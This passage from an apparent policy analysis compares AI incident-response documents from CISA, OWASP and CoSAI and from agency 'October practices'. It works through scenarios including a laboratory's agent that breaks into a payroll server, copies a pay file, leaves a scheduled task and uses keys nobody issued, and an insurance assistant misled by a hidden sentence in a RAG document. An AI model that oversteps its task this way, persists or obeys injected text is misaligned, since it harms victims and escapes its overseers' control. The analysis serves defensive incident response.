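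SANS also asks whether an organisation can prove that nobody tampered with its files, or can only say that it found no evidence of tampering. The difference matters to a payroll company because one altered bank account number could send somebody's wages to the wrong place. A transcript showing no changes would be reassuring, but it comes from the organisation whose agent broke in, and it may omit a second run. The company should compare its pay records with a backup from before the break-in and check the transcript against its own logs. Its response ends when it has removed the scheduled task, checked the records, restored the server and sent its notices.

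### Which types of incident have a procedure

The next table extends the comparison to other incidents. "Procedure" means the document has at least one step specifically for stopping or repairing that type of incident. "Definition only" means the type fits the document's definition or appears in its list, but the document has no such step.

| Type of incident | CISA playbook | OWASP guide | CoSAI framework | October practices |
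|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Definition only | Procedure | Procedure | Absent (excluded) |
| Poisoned document in a RAG store | Definition only | Procedure, but no step for deleting the document | Procedure | Absent (excluded) |
| Poisoned training data | Definition only | Procedure | Procedure | Absent; deliberate backdoors excluded |
| Theft of a model | Definition only | Procedure | Definition only | Procedure if an agent copies the weights on its own initiative |
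| Compromised software or supplier | Definition only | Procedure | Definition only | Absent |
| False or harmful answer with no attacker | Absent | Definition only | Definition only | Absent |
| Bias or falling accuracy with no attacker | Absent | Definition only | Definition only | Absent |
| Agent acts outside its task with no attacker | Unclear | Definition only | Definition only | Procedure |
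| Break-in by another organisation's agent | Unclear | Definition only | Absent | Absent; the victim receives a notice |

The OWASP and CoSAI procedures cover only incidents that involve an attacker. The October practices cover incidents without one, but only when they result from actions by agents, not from false answers or biased decisions. Two documents therefore define the mattress shop's incident, but none gives a procedure for it. A company that buys a customer service chatbot should write its own procedure for such incidents before it writes one for model theft.

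The label "Procedure" also doesn't indicate quality. OWASP's steps for a poisoned RAG store could leave the repair estimate in place. CoSAI's steps are closer to what the insurance company needs, although its prompt injection sample omits rebuilding the index, which appears in its sample for poisoned tags and its general advice on eradication.

### Steps that conventional playbooks lack

An ordinary playbook tells responders to copy disks, disable accounts and rebuild servers. The table compares six further steps that AI systems call for.

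| Added step | CISA playbook | OWASP guide | CoSAI framework | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log prompts and outputs | Partly: asks for the harmful prompt and response in a report | Yes | Yes, with retrieved documents and tool calls | Yes, with reasoning and tool calls |
| Freeze the state of the model and index | No | Partly: keeps compromised files, but late in the supply-chain procedure | Yes: weights and vector store | Partly: weights, checkpoints and environment; no specific step for an index |
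| Roll back a model | Partly: a field to report that somebody did it | Yes | Yes | Partly: rebuilds from verified weights |
| Reset memory | No | Partly: isolates suspicious sessions | Yes | Partly: removes hidden channels and other ways to persist |
| Cut off an agent's tools and credentials | Partly: asks which systems the model could reach | Partly: restricts roles and changes keys | Yes | Yes: stops the run and revokes credentials |
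| Retest behaviour | No | Yes: repeats the attack and audits the model | Yes: repeats the attack and tests for robustness and bias | Partly: replays the incident against the controls |

CoSAI's framework is the most complete on this list, and two of its entries would help the insurance company most. The frozen index shows whether the white sentence was available to the assistant on a given day, and the record of retrieved documents connects the sentence to the 41 conversations.

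The October practices are less useful to that company because the agencies wrote them mainly with agents in training and tests in mind, where a customer document store is less likely to be the problem. The replay in the practices also tests whether stronger controls would catch the agent, whereas OWASP and CoSAI test whether the system will misbehave again. The laboratory in the payroll case needs both tests.

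Several "partly" entries could mislead an organisation that uses the table to choose one document. For example, changing an agent's keys stops it only if responders know every key it holds. The laboratory's agent used two keys that nobody there had issued.

### Contradictions between the documents

The documents contradict each other most clearly on prompt injection. It is among the main threats in OWASP's and CoSAI's documents, and CISA's examples include the attack on MathGPT. Nelson treats cases where an AI system is the victim or target as meeting the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. But the October practices, which CISA and NIST also signed, exclude prompt injection from their main definition.

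The exclusion helps investigators decide where to look for a cause, but responders need to know the cause before they can apply the definition. Suppose the laboratory discovers on the fifth day that the agent had followed instructions on a web page to log in to the payroll server and copy the file. By the National Law Review's account, the action now counts as instructed, and the laboratory no longer has a control incident. OWASP's guide and CoSAI's framework, which had offered only a definition, now provide a procedure for the case.

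The classification does not change the harm to the payroll company. The file is gone, and the scheduled task was just as dangerous on the first day. A laboratory should therefore treat the classification as provisional and, in either case, shut down the agent, keep the evidence and warn victims. The classification matters later, when the laboratory repairs the cause.

An agent may also go further than the attacker asked. If the attacker had used the web page to request only a list of the server's folders, it would be hard to say that the agent was instructed to steal the pay file. The agencies' phrase "the primary cause" allows for such mixed cases but provides no rule for deciding them.

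The documents also use "data poisoning" differently. In CoSAI's list of incident types, it means contaminating training data. OWASP also applies it to poisoned document stores, and CoSAI calls one of its own samples Poison-RAG although that attack does not involve training data. The insurance company could therefore report the same estimate as either data poisoning or indirect prompt injection, and a body that counts incidents would not know that the two reports described the same kind of attack. A reporter can avoid this problem by stating where the malicious text was and what it made the system do, whatever label the form requires.

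The documents also differ on who stops a system. OWASP and CoSAI leave it to a person, though not the same one, while the October practices call for automatic shutdown. Automatic shutdown is safe for a test, which can start again the next day. Switching off an insurance assistant by mistake does more harm because thousands of customers use it, so a person on duty should probably make that decision within a fixed time. An organisation that combines the documents has to choose one approach for each system, or its engineers may wait for a decision that nobody thinks is theirs to make.

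### Which document to open first

**A model developer** whose agent has done something unexpected should start with the October practices. They contain the only procedure for an agent that acts without an attacker, and their first steps do no harm if an attacker is discovered later. If an outsider had copied the developer's model or tampered with its software supply chain, the developer would need OWASP's guide instead, since the agencies wrote no procedure for either case.

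A company that deploys a chatbot or an agent should start with the containment steps for its type of system in CoSAI's framework. The insurance company would find the step for quarantining its document store there, and the mattress shop could use the list of temporary restrictions. OWASP's guide is better before an incident, because it has much more on inventories, roles and severity scores, and fewer of its steps depend on knowing how the system works. A company whose system invented a refund rule will have to write the rest of its response itself.

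**A victim of somebody else's agent** should start with an ordinary incident response playbook. CISA's 2021 procedures for federal agencies are a good public example, and the payroll company could follow most of them without knowing that its intruder was an AI system. CISA's January 2025 checklist becomes useful once the company has server names, keys and times that other possible victims could search for. The October practices help when the laboratory calls, because they describe what the victim can reasonably expect to receive, including a timeline and the agent's transcript.
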